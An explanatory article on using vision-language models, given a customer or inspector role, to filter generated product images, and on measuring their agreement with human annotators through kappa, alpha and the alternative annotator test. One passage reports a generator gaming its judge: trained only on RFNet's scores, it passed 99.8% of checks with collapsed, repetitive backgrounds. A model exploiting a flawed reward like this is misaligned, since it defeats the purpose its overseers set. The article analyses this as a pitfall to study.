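# Using a vision-language model as a simulated customer to filter generated data, and when its decisions can be trusted

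## How generated items are filtered by a model instead of people

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers who generate many images use VLMs to decide which to keep. They show the VLM one image at a time with an instruction, and a program extracts an acceptance or rejection from the answer. This step is a *filter*, and only the items it accepts enter the dataset. The model or program that produced the items is the *generator*.

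If the items are product photographs, the instruction can contain a *role prompt*, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, in this case a customer. A VLM given this role is a *simulated customer*. An online shop could generate 1,000 photographs of its products, show each one to a simulated customer and publish those it accepts. This saves the shop from paying people to review the photographs, but it relies on the model to decide roughly as they would have. To check how closely the model's decisions match people's, developers compare them with *human reference labels*, which are human annotators' decisions on the same items, usually combined by majority vote.

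### Review by people

People still do some of this filtering. *DreamRealm* (2026), a study of errors in vision-language models, used twelve professional annotators to judge whether edited images supported their accompanying text responses. Each annotator checked 500 samples per hour, at 0.0568 yuan per sample. At that rate, checking the shop's 1,000 photographs would take two annotator-hours and cost about 57 yuan, so there would be little need to automate it. Checking a hundred million images would take 200,000 annotator-hours and cost about 5.7 million yuan.

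At that price, a single annotator looked quickly at each sample, and a second check covered only a tenth of the data. Careful annotation is far slower. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image generation, cites a benchmark for which three experts rated every image and the organisers capped each expert at 200 samples a week to prevent fatigue.

The Chinese online retailer JD.com makes advertising images by having an image generator paint a background around a picture of a real product. Many of the results would mislead a customer, for example by showing a massage chair smaller than a cabinet or a product floating in the air. Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback*, had annotators with advertising experience label 1,058,230 such images. The annotators saw the original product picture,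 its caption and the generated image, and put the image into one of five classes. One class was "available", meaning fit for use, and the other four were for faults: wrong position in space, wrong size, a product that hardly stands out from the background, or a background that adds parts such as legs or a pedestal to the product. If an image had several faults, the annotators recorded the worst.

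With these labels the company trained an inspection model, RFNet. It is a classifier built for this one job and takes no written instructions, so it is more a forerunner of the prompted VLM than an example of one. Besides the generated image, RFNet receives the original product picture, the caption, a depth map and a map outlining the most prominent object. The original picture matters most among these extra inputs, because the finished advertisement alone doesn't show whether, for example, the legs under a cabinet belong to the cabinet. Average precision fell by 6.41 points when Du and colleagues left the product picture out. On 1,000 test images, the full model recognised 85% of those that the annotators had called available. JD.com's system could then generate and inspect images without a person until one passed or the system reached its limit on attempts.

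An annotator labels a picture "available" after finding none of the four faults. The label does not measure whether customers would like the picture or buy the product.

### From language models as judges to routine filtering

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than crowd workers at about a thirtieth of the cost. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong language models agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) ran a similar test on models that also take images, such as GPT-4V.

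By 2026, models were routinely filtering more generated data than any annotation team could. Xiaohongshu's *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese social media company prepared data for an image-editing model. Human experts labelled 100,000 examples, half of them deliberately spoiled by rewriting the editing instruction so that it no longer matched the picture. The company trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open VLM, on these labels, then used it to screen more than 100 million samples and discard those in which the edit did not follow the instruction or the picture looked poor.

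Wu and colleagues place VLM scoring after automatic quality measures that take little compute, such as sharpness, and before any human review. Some of the pipelines they survey keep 5% of what they generate and others 75%. Some developers generate far more than they need and select strictly, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean the generator is bad. Others put the effort into better generation and discard little.

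### The pipeline step by step

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate training data for visual skills that VLMs lack, such as telling which of two objects is closer to the camera. A language model writes a question, its answer and a detailed description of an image in which that answer is true. An image generator then draws the description. Sometimes the answer is false in the resulting image because the generator got a detail wrong, such as drawing a sailboat with its bow pointing right instead of left.

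Generated items can also come from ordinary graphics software instead of an AI model. *BlendFusion* (Venkatesh and Velury, 2026) used such software to render views of three-dimensional scenes, and many of the views were dark, empty or unrecognisable.

The VLM judges each item by the standard set in its prompt, and a role prompt is one way to set that standard. Zhou and colleagues combine the question and answer into one statement ("The sailboat's bow is pointing left") and ask the VLM whether it matches the image overall, ignoring minor details. Venkatesh and Velury wanted images that are easy to caption, so their much longer prompt lists grounds for rejection, including a subject with more than 30% cut off. An ugly picture of a clearly recognisable chair might satisfy both prompts and still be useless to a shop.

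In the simplest case, the model gives its decision as a single word. Zhou and colleagues require one line with YES or NO, and only a YES counts as acceptance. Venkatesh and Velury require GOOD or BAD with a short reason. Other developers ask for scores. In *CameraEditor* (2026), a vision-language model rates each pair of images on five criteria, and the lowest rating caps the total, so a sharp picture cannot make up for wrong geometry. Developers who use scores must also choose a threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer bad items through but discards more good ones.

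All these filters judge each item on its own, which *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) calls pointwise evaluation. This method is simple and suits a stream of items. However, the paper notes that a judge that never compares two items side by side may miss differences in quality between them. A model can also score one item higher than another but prefer the lower-scored item when it compares them directly.

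Venkatesh and Velury's published per-scene counts add up to 51,264 rendered images. Simple checks for darkness and empty frames left 17,332. The VLM accepted 11,224 of these and rejected the rest, about a third. Its acceptance rate ranged from 32% for a barbershop to 86% for a city square. A final selection for quality and variety reduced the dataset to 7,500 images.

Zhou and colleagues allow a rejected image a limited number of repairs. If it still fails, the program discards both the image and the question and starts over. It continues until it has 1,000 accepted samples for each of ten skills.

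The items that pass the filter are usually used to train a model. Zhou and colleagues tested three models, and training on the 10,000 samples raised the smallest one's score on a benchmark of spatial understanding from 66.0% to 76.5%.

Developers also tend to filter more carefully when they use the kept items as a test. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) presents a dataset of questions about images, some of which contain a part that a model should decline to answer. An automatic filter screened every sample, and test samples also had to pass a check by crowd workers. The extra check makes sense because a wrong test item can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong each time someone runs the test, whereas one wrong sample among thousands may do little harm in training.

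### Filter, evaluator and reward

The same judge has uses besides filtering. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes data construction, which includes filtering, from performance evaluation, where the judge scores a system for a report, and model enhancement, where its scores serve as a training signal, or *reward*. JD.com used RFNet for all of these, and its figures show that a mistake has different consequences in each.

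Each mistake a filter makes affects one item. A bad photograph that passes reaches customers or enters the training data. If the filter rejects a good photograph, another has to be generated, which is often inexpensive, but the loss is larger if the filter keeps rejecting photographs of the same kind of product.

Only an evaluator's total is reported, so its individual mistakes matter little if they cancel out, but they distort the total if they mostly go in one direction. RFNet rated 56.4% of the original generator's images as available, while experienced annotators, following the instructions used for the training labels, rated 70.1% as available. After Du and colleagues improved the generator, the figures were 85.5% for RFNet and 86.3% for the annotators. RFNet therefore measured an improvement of 29 points, compared with the annotators' 16. RFNet and the annotators still ranked all six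 methods in the comparison in the same order, so RFNet correctly identified the best method even though it overstated the improvement.

Using the judge's scores as a reward trains the generator to make high-scoring images more often, so any kind of bad image that the judge overrates becomes more common with each round. When Du and colleagues trained the generator on RFNet's feedback alone, 99.8% of its images passed. Their backgrounds had collapsed into plain repetition, and a plain background has none of the four faults on the annotators' list.

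Xiaohongshu, by contrast, uses its own judge models to filter the data and supply the training reward, but uses a separate model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score the benchmark. The published score therefore does not come from the models that supplied the generator's reward.

### The running example

The shop uses the simulated customer to filter its 1,000 generated photographs. Suppose human annotators also look at every photograph and find 300 acceptable. The simulated customer accepts 90% of those 300 and 20% of the other 700. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

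| Human reference label | Simulated customer accepts | Simulated customer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Bad | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The table has 140 *false accepts*, which are items that the filter keeps but whose human reference label is "reject". It also has 30 *false rejects*, which are items that the filter discards but whose human reference label is "accept".

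The *sensitivity* of the filter, usually called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of truly good items that it accepts, 270 out of 300, or 90%. The *false-accept rate* is the share of truly bad items that it accepts, 140 out of 700, or 20%. This differs from the share of accepted photographs that are bad, which is 140 out of 410. The *base rate* is the share of generated items that are good before filtering, 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Unlike the other two rates, it describes the generator rather than the filter.

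Zhou and colleagues filled in the same kind of table for a real filter. They checked all 140 images from one production run by hand, including the 40 the VLM had rejected, because checking only the accepted images would have revealed no false rejects. The VLM had accepted 99 good images and 1 bad one, and had rejected 10 good and 30 bad. Its sensitivity was therefore 91%, close to the invented shop's. The false-accept rate was 3%, and the base rate was 78%. Because only 31 of the images were bad, a second false accept would have doubled the 3% rate.

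## What it means to ask the model to play a customer

The shop's figures of 90% and 20% compare the simulated customer with human annotators, so they depend on what the shop asked the annotators to decide. It could have given them a list of faults to look for, or asked whether a customer would be happy with the photograph. The instruction "act as a customer" doesn't specify which of these judgments the model should make.

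### Standard, prediction or tone

The role can be a short way to state a standard. The shop wants photographs good enough to sell from, and it names a person they must satisfy instead of writing out rules. *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (2024), which used a VLM to steer an image generator, has similar roles that specify what the image is for, such as a teacher who wants illustrations that make lessons more engaging and a journalist who needs a picture to draw attention to an article.

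The same words can also mean that the model should predict what real buyers would do. In that case, a sensible judgement of the photograph can still be wrong, because buyers may care about other things.

Or the role may change only the tone of the model's answers. The model might write that it would love to have the product in its kitchen when told to be a customer, and that it sees no defects when told to be an inspector, but accept the same photographs in both roles.

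If one of the 1,000 photographs shows a mug with a small chip in the rim, an inspector would reject it and a bargain hunter would accept it. If the role states a standard, the shop's own rules decide who is right. Where those rules exclude visible damage, the bargain hunter is wrong, however many people would buy the mug. If the role asks for a prediction, the answer depends on the buyers and the price. The mug might sell at half price but not as a wedding present, and asking the model to play "a customer" doesn't specify which situation is meant. If the role affects only the tone, the model makes the same decision in either role, and the shop gains nothing by including one.

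Developers can check a standard by having annotators apply written guidelines. In *Design Your Ad* (2026), a study of personalised advertising, people checked generated images for much the same faults as JD.com's annotators did. The guidelines also settle borderline cases. For example, a product on a stand is acceptable, but an extra object attached to the product's edge is not if it could mislead a buyer.

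A prediction needs records of real purchases, which are slow to collect and which a shop doesn't have for photographs it never published. It is easier to have annotators imagine the customer. In *ServImage*, Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 1,070 paid design jobs, worth about $295,000 in total, from two Chinese freelance platforms and had 16 image models produce some 33,000 images for them. Trained annotators then decided whether the client would have approved and paid for each image. On a sample of 2,000 images, two annotators gave the same answer only 68% of the time, and a third settled the rest. The labels are informed guesses about clients, so a model's agreement with them measures how well it matches the annotators, not the clients themselves.

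A developer needs no labels to check whether the role changes only the model's tone. They can run the same images with and without the role and count how many decisions change.

### The argument for substitution

The case for replacing people with a simulated customer rests on four premises:

1. The standard the developer wants is what customers would accept.
2. The model has learned that standard.
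3. The role prompt brings it out.
4. The image shows the model what a customer would judge by.

If all four premises hold, the filter keeps roughly what customers would accept. Testing premise 2 requires a comparison with real customers' decisions, and testing premise 4 requires studying the mistakes VLMs make when they read images. Premise 1 concerns the purpose of the data, and premise 3 concerns the prompt.

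### Whether customers set the standard

Premise 1 is false for much generated data. Customers' tastes have no bearing on whether a picture of a sailboat matches its caption.

It is only partly true for product photographs. A customer who saw only the finished advertisement might well have liked JD.com's undersized massage chair, but would have complained after delivery. If the generator invented the chip in the mug, the photograph misrepresents an undamaged product, even if a bargain hunter would buy a chipped one. If the real mug is chipped and the generator smoothed the rim, customers will accept the photograph more readily and then return the mug. A shop therefore needs an accuracy rule that doesn't depend on what customers would accept.

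Premise 1 is more plausible when the shop is choosing among accurate photographs and wants the ones that sell. The shop must still decide whose acceptance counts. In the design jobs, the customer was the business that ordered the image, whose standard differs from a general liking for attractive pictures. Ji and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score every image from 0 to 5 on several qualities. For meeting the client's stated requirements, accepted images averaged 3.48 and rejected ones 2.82. For aesthetic quality, accepted images averaged 4.14 and rejected ones 4.15. The annotators followed guidelines modelled on the platforms' own, which may have directed their attention to the requirements. Shoppers could well give more weight to looks. But a model that played the customer by choosing beautiful pictures would have been of little use for these jobs.

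Customers also normally buy products, at a price and for a reason, rather than accept or reject photographs. *TwinStore* (2026), a simulated shop in which a VLM plays the shoppers, supplies much of this context. The model receives a picture of a shelf with sixteen packs, each with a price tag, along with a description of the shopper, the shopper's mood and reason for the trip, the time of day and the contents of the basket. *TwinStore* doesn't filter data, but its inputs show how much a one-line customer prompt leaves out. Whether a customer would take the chipped mug depends on its price, so a model that isn't given a price has to assume one.

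### Whether the role brings out the customer's standard

Premise 3 requires that giving the model a role changes its decisions and brings them closer to those of the people the role represents. The evidence that the role changes the model's decisions is stronger than the evidence that it brings them closer to those people's decisions.

In *Focus Gen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 simulated people, each with a demographic profile and a life story of about 1,000 tokens. Before a design task, each simulated person answered questions about its tastes. A language model in that role then criticised generated images and revised the instructions for them, up to five times. The resulting images varied more than those of a generic assistant, according to both an automatic measure and human viewers, but less than those based on comparable groups of real people. The role therefore affected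 the results, but Choi and colleagues state that their tests do not establish faithfulness to the individual persona. A test of faithfulness could check whether people prefer images made from their own profile to images made from someone else's.

Research on search engines has tested more closely whether personas bring a model's judgements nearer to people's. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) gave personas to language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. For each query, it tested whether a persona's judgements agreed better with those of human assessors than did the judgements of UMBRELA, an existing method of judging relevance with a language model. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. The personas did not consistently improve agreement, and they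 moved GPT-4o further from the human judgements on the more interpretive queries, where a point of view might be expected to help most.

A simulated customer can match the average customer and still misrepresent how customers differ. If 60% of customers would accept the chipped mug, a model that always accepts it agrees with the majority but leaves out the 40% who would refuse it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) therefore compares the distribution of a model's labels with the distribution within the demographic group named in the prompt. According to its subtitle, this kind of prompting helps some groups and hurts others.

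How well a model plays a role also depends on whether people agree with one another. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges and language models with personas each chose between chatbot answers. On the original prompts, models and people agreed 89.5% of the time, and people agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. On prompts personalised for particular users, models and people agreed only 50% of the time, and people agreed with one another 40% of the time, yet the models still agreed with one another every time. The personalised set was small, and the researchers had selected items with high consensus, which accounts for at least part of the models' perfect agreement. Even so, a shop would learn little about its real customers if three simulated ones gave the same answer on a matter of taste.

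A description of what a person wants seems to work better than a label. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose the answers that each of 50 famous people would prefer. Human annotators agreed with 78% of its choices, though they were guessing too. Earlier research cited in the paper found that GPT-4 was about as good as an outsider at judging someone's preferences, and less reliable than the person concerned. Tang and colleagues then gave Zephyr, a small language model, either the famous person's name or a written account of the person's background and preferences, and measured how often it favoured GPT-4's choice. The name helped slightly and the written account helped more, but GPT-4 had also written the accounts, so the test favoured them. Still, the word "customer" conveys far less information than a famous person's name, which itself helped only slightly.

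All these experiments except the one by Choi and colleagues concern text. For photographs, the evidence about expert roles is discouraging. *Cost Savings from Automatic Quality Assessment of Generated Images* (Giro-i-Nieto, Andreou and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's Nova Pro, a VLM, on pictures of products with generated backgrounds. The prompt told the model it had expertise in professional photography for e-commerce and design, then asked about one type of fault at a time. Asked whether the product was the wrong size for its surroundings, the model rejected a fifth of the images. Only 2.2% of those had the fault, about the same share as among images rejected at random. Small classifiers trained on annotators' labels did better on four of the six types of fault. Giro-i-Nieto and colleagues didn't run the model without the role, so the role may have helped a little, but not enough to make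 the model an expert.

Labelled examples can teach a general model a standard it lacks. In the study of design jobs, a plain Qwen model predicted the annotators' payment decisions with 72% accuracy. The annotators had rejected about two-thirds of the images, so a program that rejected everything would have scored around 65%. After Ji and colleagues trained the model on the quality scores and the annotators' decisions, its accuracy rose to 82%.

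### Roles in published image filters

Published filter prompts that give the model a role usually make it an inspector. *CURVTON-205K* (2026), a dataset of generated pictures of people in clothes they never tried on, uses a prompt that casts the VLM as an expert evaluator. The model compares the generated picture with photographs of the person and the garment. It must immediately reject any picture with a severe failure, such as a duplicated head, and then check the pose, the garment and the finer details of the others in a fixed order.

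The prompt in *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a study of how to label online shops' products at lower cost, describes the model as an expert system for quality assurance and then gives rules with examples. Props are acceptable only if the product remains the main focus, and a picture of a set of two nightstands fails if it shows only one. A model could apply the nightstand rule just as well without being told that it is an expert.

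*Visual Persuasion* (2026) gives a VLM a customer role in a task close to filtering. The process starts with an instruction to make a product more appealing to shoppers without changing the product itself. A VLM then chooses between two versions of the picture and explains what would have made it choose the other, and the next round of editing uses that explanation. The study words the judge's prompt in several ways, and the wordings require different judgments. In one, the model is a shopping agent that recommends one of two products to a user, so it has to apply its own standard of a good purchase. In another, it is an expert shopper that has to predict which version more people would want to buy. Neither prompt gives an acceptance rate, because the model picks one picture in every comparison, even when both are bad.

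No published study appears to have used a VLM as a simulated customer to accept or reject generated images and compared its decisions with people's, so the shop would have to make that comparison itself. The filter that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand tests only whether a statement matches an image, so its low error rates don't show how well a VLM can judge what customers would accept.

### Checklists instead of a role

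A developer who knows what the customer should care about can turn those criteria into yes-or-no questions. The grocery delivery company Instacart does this in PIXEL, its internal platform for generating food images. According to Instacart's *Introducing PIXEL*, a language model writes a set of questions for each project, such as whether the image has a warm neutral background or contains anything other than food. A VLM answers them for each image, and the image passes if enough of the answers are satisfactory. If it fails, a language model uses the failed questions to rewrite the instruction for the generator, and the process repeats until an image passes. The prompts Instacart describes don't tell a model to play a customer.

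Instacart reports that this feedback loop raised the share of images its human judges approved from 20% to 85%. The 85% applies to the final images, after both filtering and regeneration, so it doesn't show how many good images the VLM rejected along the way. Filtering alone would have had to be very accurate to produce the increase. If 20 of 100 images are good and a filter accepts 18 of them, it can accept only 3 of the 80 bad ones for 85% of the accepted images to be good. The rewritten instructions probably produced much of the increase, and a bare "no" from a simulated customer could not have guided the rewriting because it doesn't identify what to change.

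A checklist also makes a mistaken standard easier to find and correct. In early tests at Amazon, the VLM tended to approve only pictures with very simple backgrounds, which were less valuable to the shop. Giro-i-Nieto and colleagues then added a rule against solid or uniform backgrounds. The final prompt describes the photographer's expertise and states what the photographer should want.

More detail in the prompt can make a filter too strict. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited pictures from a robot's cameras to find out which changes in its surroundings would make it fail. An image model produced four edited versions of each picture, and a VLM chose the best or rejected them all. When the VLM was given the full instruction written for the image model, it rejected many acceptable edits. The instruction for adding a black bin to the scene, for example,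 specifies the bin's size and position and requires that it hide no other object, that the lighting stay the same and that the bin be "exquisitely rendered". Such details may help an image model produce a good picture, but a judge can treat each one as another reason to reject it.

The same thing happens with a checklist if an image must pass every question. If the VLM wrongly fails 2% of good images on each of ten questions, independently, only 82% of the good images pass all ten. PIXEL's rule, which counts the questions passed, avoids some of this loss, but it also allows passes on trivial questions to offset a serious fault. The instruction for doubtful cases also affects the result. When checking a client's requirements, Ji and colleagues instruct the model to mark a requirement as unmet whenever the image alone doesn't settle it, which pushes every uncertain case towards rejection.

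Some developers ask about each fault separately. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) screens training examples with five calls to Google's Gemini, each with its own instructions. One call tells the model to act as an auditor and check only whether the image depicts the user's request. That call omits the accompanying written analysis so that it can't influence the answer. This approach takes five calls instead of one, but the developer can see which check each example failed.

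A checklist covers only the faults someone thought of, so a chipped mug passes if no question mentions damage. A model playing a customer might catch the chip, because it is asked more broadly whether anyone would want the mug. A shop could therefore use explicit questions for known faults and add one broad question in the customer role, provided it can show that the broad question improves the decisions.

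### Testing the role with an ablation

An *ablation* is an experiment that changes or removes one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed. To test the effect of the role, the shop shows the same VLM the same photographs under three prompts that differ only in their opening. One begins "You are a customer of an online homeware shop", another begins "You are a quality inspector for an online homeware shop", and the neutral prompt has no role. All three then ask whether the photograph is acceptable and require a YES or NO answer. The shop compares each set of decisions with the human reference labels.

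The table shows a possible result for the 1,000 photographs. All three rows are invented, and the customer row repeats the running example.

| Prompt | Good photographs accepted (of 300) | Bad photographs accepted (of 700) | Decisions that match the label (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 270 | 140 | 830 |
| Neutral | 258 | 133 | 825 |
| Inspector | 195 | 35 | 860 |

The inspector prompt matches the most labels, but it discards 105 good photographs, while the customer prompt discards 30. Most of this difference could come from strictness. A more lenient model would also accept more good photographs and more bad ones, even if it were no better at predicting customers' decisions.

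The customer and neutral prompts are much closer. The shop should check whether the role helps by looking at the photographs on which the two disagree. Suppose there are 45, and the customer prompt matches the label on 25 and the neutral prompt on 20. Forty-five tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time, so this result gives no good reason to include the role.

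The shop should also try several wordings of each role and run each prompt twice, because a VLM can answer the same question differently on different runs. If the answers from two wordings of the customer role differ as much as the answers from the customer and neutral prompts, the shop has measured the effect of wording rather than the role.

The choice of labels can decide which prompt scores higher. Annotators who apply a list of faults are working as inspectors, so their labels will tend to favour the inspector prompt. The shop can collect a second set of labels for a few hundred photographs by showing people the price and asking them to decide as customers. Where the two sets differ, as they might for the chipped mug, the shop can see whether the customer prompt follows the shop's rules or the imagined customer's wishes.

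## Measuring agreement with human annotators

For each of its 1,000 photographs, the shop has one decision from the simulated customer and one from the human annotators. The simplest way to compare them is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which the two decisions match. Both sides accept 270 photographs and both reject 560:

raw agreement = (270 + 560) / 1,000 = 83%

A program that rejected every photograph would agree with the annotators 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 photographs are bad. Some of the 83% agreement is therefore due to chance.

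### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two judges kept their acceptance rates but decided independently. The simulated customer accepts 41% of the photographs and the annotators accept 30%. By chance, both would accept 0.41 × 0.30 = 12.3% and both would reject 0.59 × 0.70 = 41.3%, so pₑ is 53.6%.

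κ = (0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The program that rejects everything scores 0. For the 140 images that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand, raw agreement was 92% and kappa works out to 0.79.

Kappa depends on the base rate as well as on the filter. Suppose the shop switches to a worse generator, and only 50 of 1,000 photographs are good. The simulated customer still accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Raw agreement falls only from 83% to 80.5%, but kappa drops from 0.63 to 0.25. A kappa measured on one generator's output is therefore a poor guide to the same filter's kappa on another's. Kappa also doesn't distinguish between accepting bad photographs and rejecting good ones. In the invented comparison of prompts, the strict inspector prompt has a kappa of 0.64 and the lenient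 customer prompt 0.63, so filters with nearly equal kappas can produce very different data.

Cohen's kappa compares two judges. When there are more, or when some annotators have skipped some items, researchers often use *Krippendorff's alpha* (α):

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For ratings, alpha can give large differences more weight than small ones. If the shop treats the simulated customer and the annotators' majority vote as two judges, Dₒ is 17%, Dₑ is about 46% and alpha is again 0.63.

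Alpha can also measure agreement between models. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it in *MDMR-Bench* to choose between two ways of questioning VLMs about generated images. The VLMs agreed much more when they answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions than when they gave scores. That is a reason to prefer checklists, but models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so the shop still needs human labels.

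### How well people agree with one another

Whether 83% is a good result depends on how often two people would agree about the same photographs. If they agree 84% of the time, the simulated customer agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. If they agree 98% of the time, the simulated customer makes many mistakes that a person wouldn't.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares language models with human annotators on ten datasets, two of which show that a raw agreement percentage can mislead. In one, crowd workers chose which of 16 relationships connected two words, and pairs of workers agreed only 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority on 39% of the items and still passed as an acceptable substitute for a human annotator. In the other, experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations and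 agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the items but failed, even though the test was more lenient there.

The shop has to compare the model and the annotators on equal terms. A majority vote is steadier than a single annotator, so a model usually agrees with the vote more often than with any one person. Suppose each of three annotators gives the answer most people would give 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree 68% of the time, but a model exactly as good as each of them matches their majority vote 74% of the time. Comparing these two figures would make the model look better than a single annotator when it is equally good.

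A model can also agree with individual annotators more often than they agree with one another, as happened on the personalised prompts in *From Feelings to Metrics*. A model that always gave the answer most people would give would match each of these three annotators 80% of the time. Such a model may predict the consensus well, but the consensus may not be worth predicting if people disagree because their tastes differ.

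### What a majority vote hides

*DesignPref* (2025) shows that trained people can disagree widely. Twenty professional designers made about 12,000 pairwise comparisons of generated user interfaces. Their agreement on which design was better was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Their written reasons suggest that they disagreed because they gave different weight to different aspects of a design, not because they were careless. Models trained on the majority vote often predicted an individual designer's choices poorly. Models fitted to that designer did better, even with a twentieth of the examples.

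A majority vote gives unanimous and narrow decisions the same label. If 60% of customers would accept a photograph, a panel of three annotators drawn at random from all customers would accept it by majority 65% of the time, and a second such panel would contradict the first 46% of the time. If the simulated customer disagrees with the label on this photograph, the shop learns almost nothing about the simulated customer.

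The shop should therefore keep each annotator's decision, not only the vote, so that it can calculate agreement separately for unanimous and split photographs. When the filter disagrees with a unanimous vote, for example by accepting a cabinet with an extra leg, the filter is probably wrong. On split photographs, the shop has to decide whose taste it wants to serve, which it can't determine from any measure of agreement.

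### The alternative annotator test

Unlike these measures, a test proposed by Calderon and colleagues gives a threshold at which a model may replace a person. It compares the model with each annotator in turn and checks which of the two better matches the remaining annotators. The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label the same 100 photographs, which the simulated customer also judges.

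1. The shop leaves Ana out. Ben's and Chloe's labels are now the standard.
2. For each photograph, the shop works out what share of the remaining annotators agrees with the simulated customer and what share agrees with Ana. The higher share wins. If Ana and the simulated customer gave the same answer, they tie. They also tie if they differ and Ben and Chloe differ too, because each then has one supporter.
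3. The shop counts the results. Say Ana wins 11 photographs, the simulated customer wins 5, and 84 are ties. A tie counts for both sides, so the simulated customer did at least as well as Ana on 89% of the photographs, and Ana did at least as well as the simulated customer on 95%.
4. The shop subtracts an allowance, written ε, from Ana's figure, because a model costs less than a person. With an allowance of 0.15, the simulated customer's 89% has to beat 80%. A paired t-test checks whether the lead could easily be luck. Here the p-value, the probability of so large a lead if the simulated customer were in fact no better than the reduced target, is about 0.013.
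5. The shop repeats the steps for Ben and Chloe. Say the p-values are 0.004 for Ben and 0.20 for Chloe. Three tests give three opportunities for a lucky win, so a correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, tightens the usual limit of 0.05. With three annotators, the limits are about 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The results for Ben and Ana are within their limits and the result for Chloe isn't.
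6. The simulated customer has beaten two annotators out of three. It passes, because the test requires at least half.

Ana won more than twice as many photographs as the simulated customer, which "beat" her only because of the 0.15 allowance. With an allowance of 0.10, the p-value for Ana would have been about 0.16, and the simulated customer would have failed to beat her.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. In their experiments, almost every model failed on almost every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given what human annotators cost, not that it is as good as a person. The suggested values give the model the most leeway against the best annotators, which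 makes sense if the alternative is to hire no expert, but less sense if a mistake is expensive. The shop should choose its allowance before it sees the results.

The test also has a measure for comparing several models or prompts, the *average advantage probability*. This is the figure from step 3 (89% in Ana's case) averaged over the annotators. It doesn't depend on the allowance, and it distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one.

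One of the ten datasets resembles the inspection of photographs, with six trained students rating pictures of skin lesions for five features. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six students, and GPT-4o beat none. When Calderon and colleagues tested each feature separately, every model that could take images passed on colour, but the models had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. Newer models may well judge shapes better. Still, a shop that tested only its filter's overall decisions could miss similar unevenness, for example that the filter detects bad lighting but not a lopsided teapot.

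Examples in the prompt helped more than reasoning did. Nearly all the models improved when the prompt contained four items with their majority labels. On a dataset of summary ratings, two models passed with these examples, whereas none had passed without them. Telling the models to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases.

The test has a serious weakness when most items have the same label. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the top score would pass on part of the summary dataset, where the human label was the top score 89% of the time. Similarly, suppose only 5 of the shop's 100 photographs are good, and the three annotators agree on all 100. A filter that rejects everything ties with each annotator on 95 photographs and loses on the other 5. With an allowance of 0.15 it passes, although it would leave the shop with no photographs. Weighting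 each photograph by the inverse of its label's frequency fixes this, because the 5 good photographs together then count as much as the 95 bad ones. The filter then loses half the total weight and fails.

Careless annotators can also make a model look good, because they are easy to outperform. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another, and to use a small allowance if they agreed poorly. Passing the test justifies replacing one annotator, but the shop's reference label is the vote of several annotators, which is a harder standard to meet.

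### Equivalence with design experts

If experts are scarce, the shop may prefer to compare the model with the less qualified people who would otherwise do the work. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for this, which compares how closely the model and non-experts match one expert's annotations.

*AI Judges in Design* (2025), by researchers at MIT and other universities, used a similar comparison for early engineering sketches. Experts, three trained novices and four VLM judges rated the sketches for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The best VLM judge had examples with text and images in its prompt and reasoned before answering. Its agreement with the experts reached expert level for uniqueness and drawing quality. It agreed with the experts at least as well as most of the novices did in all six runs for uniqueness and creativity, and in five of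 the six for drawing quality and usefulness.

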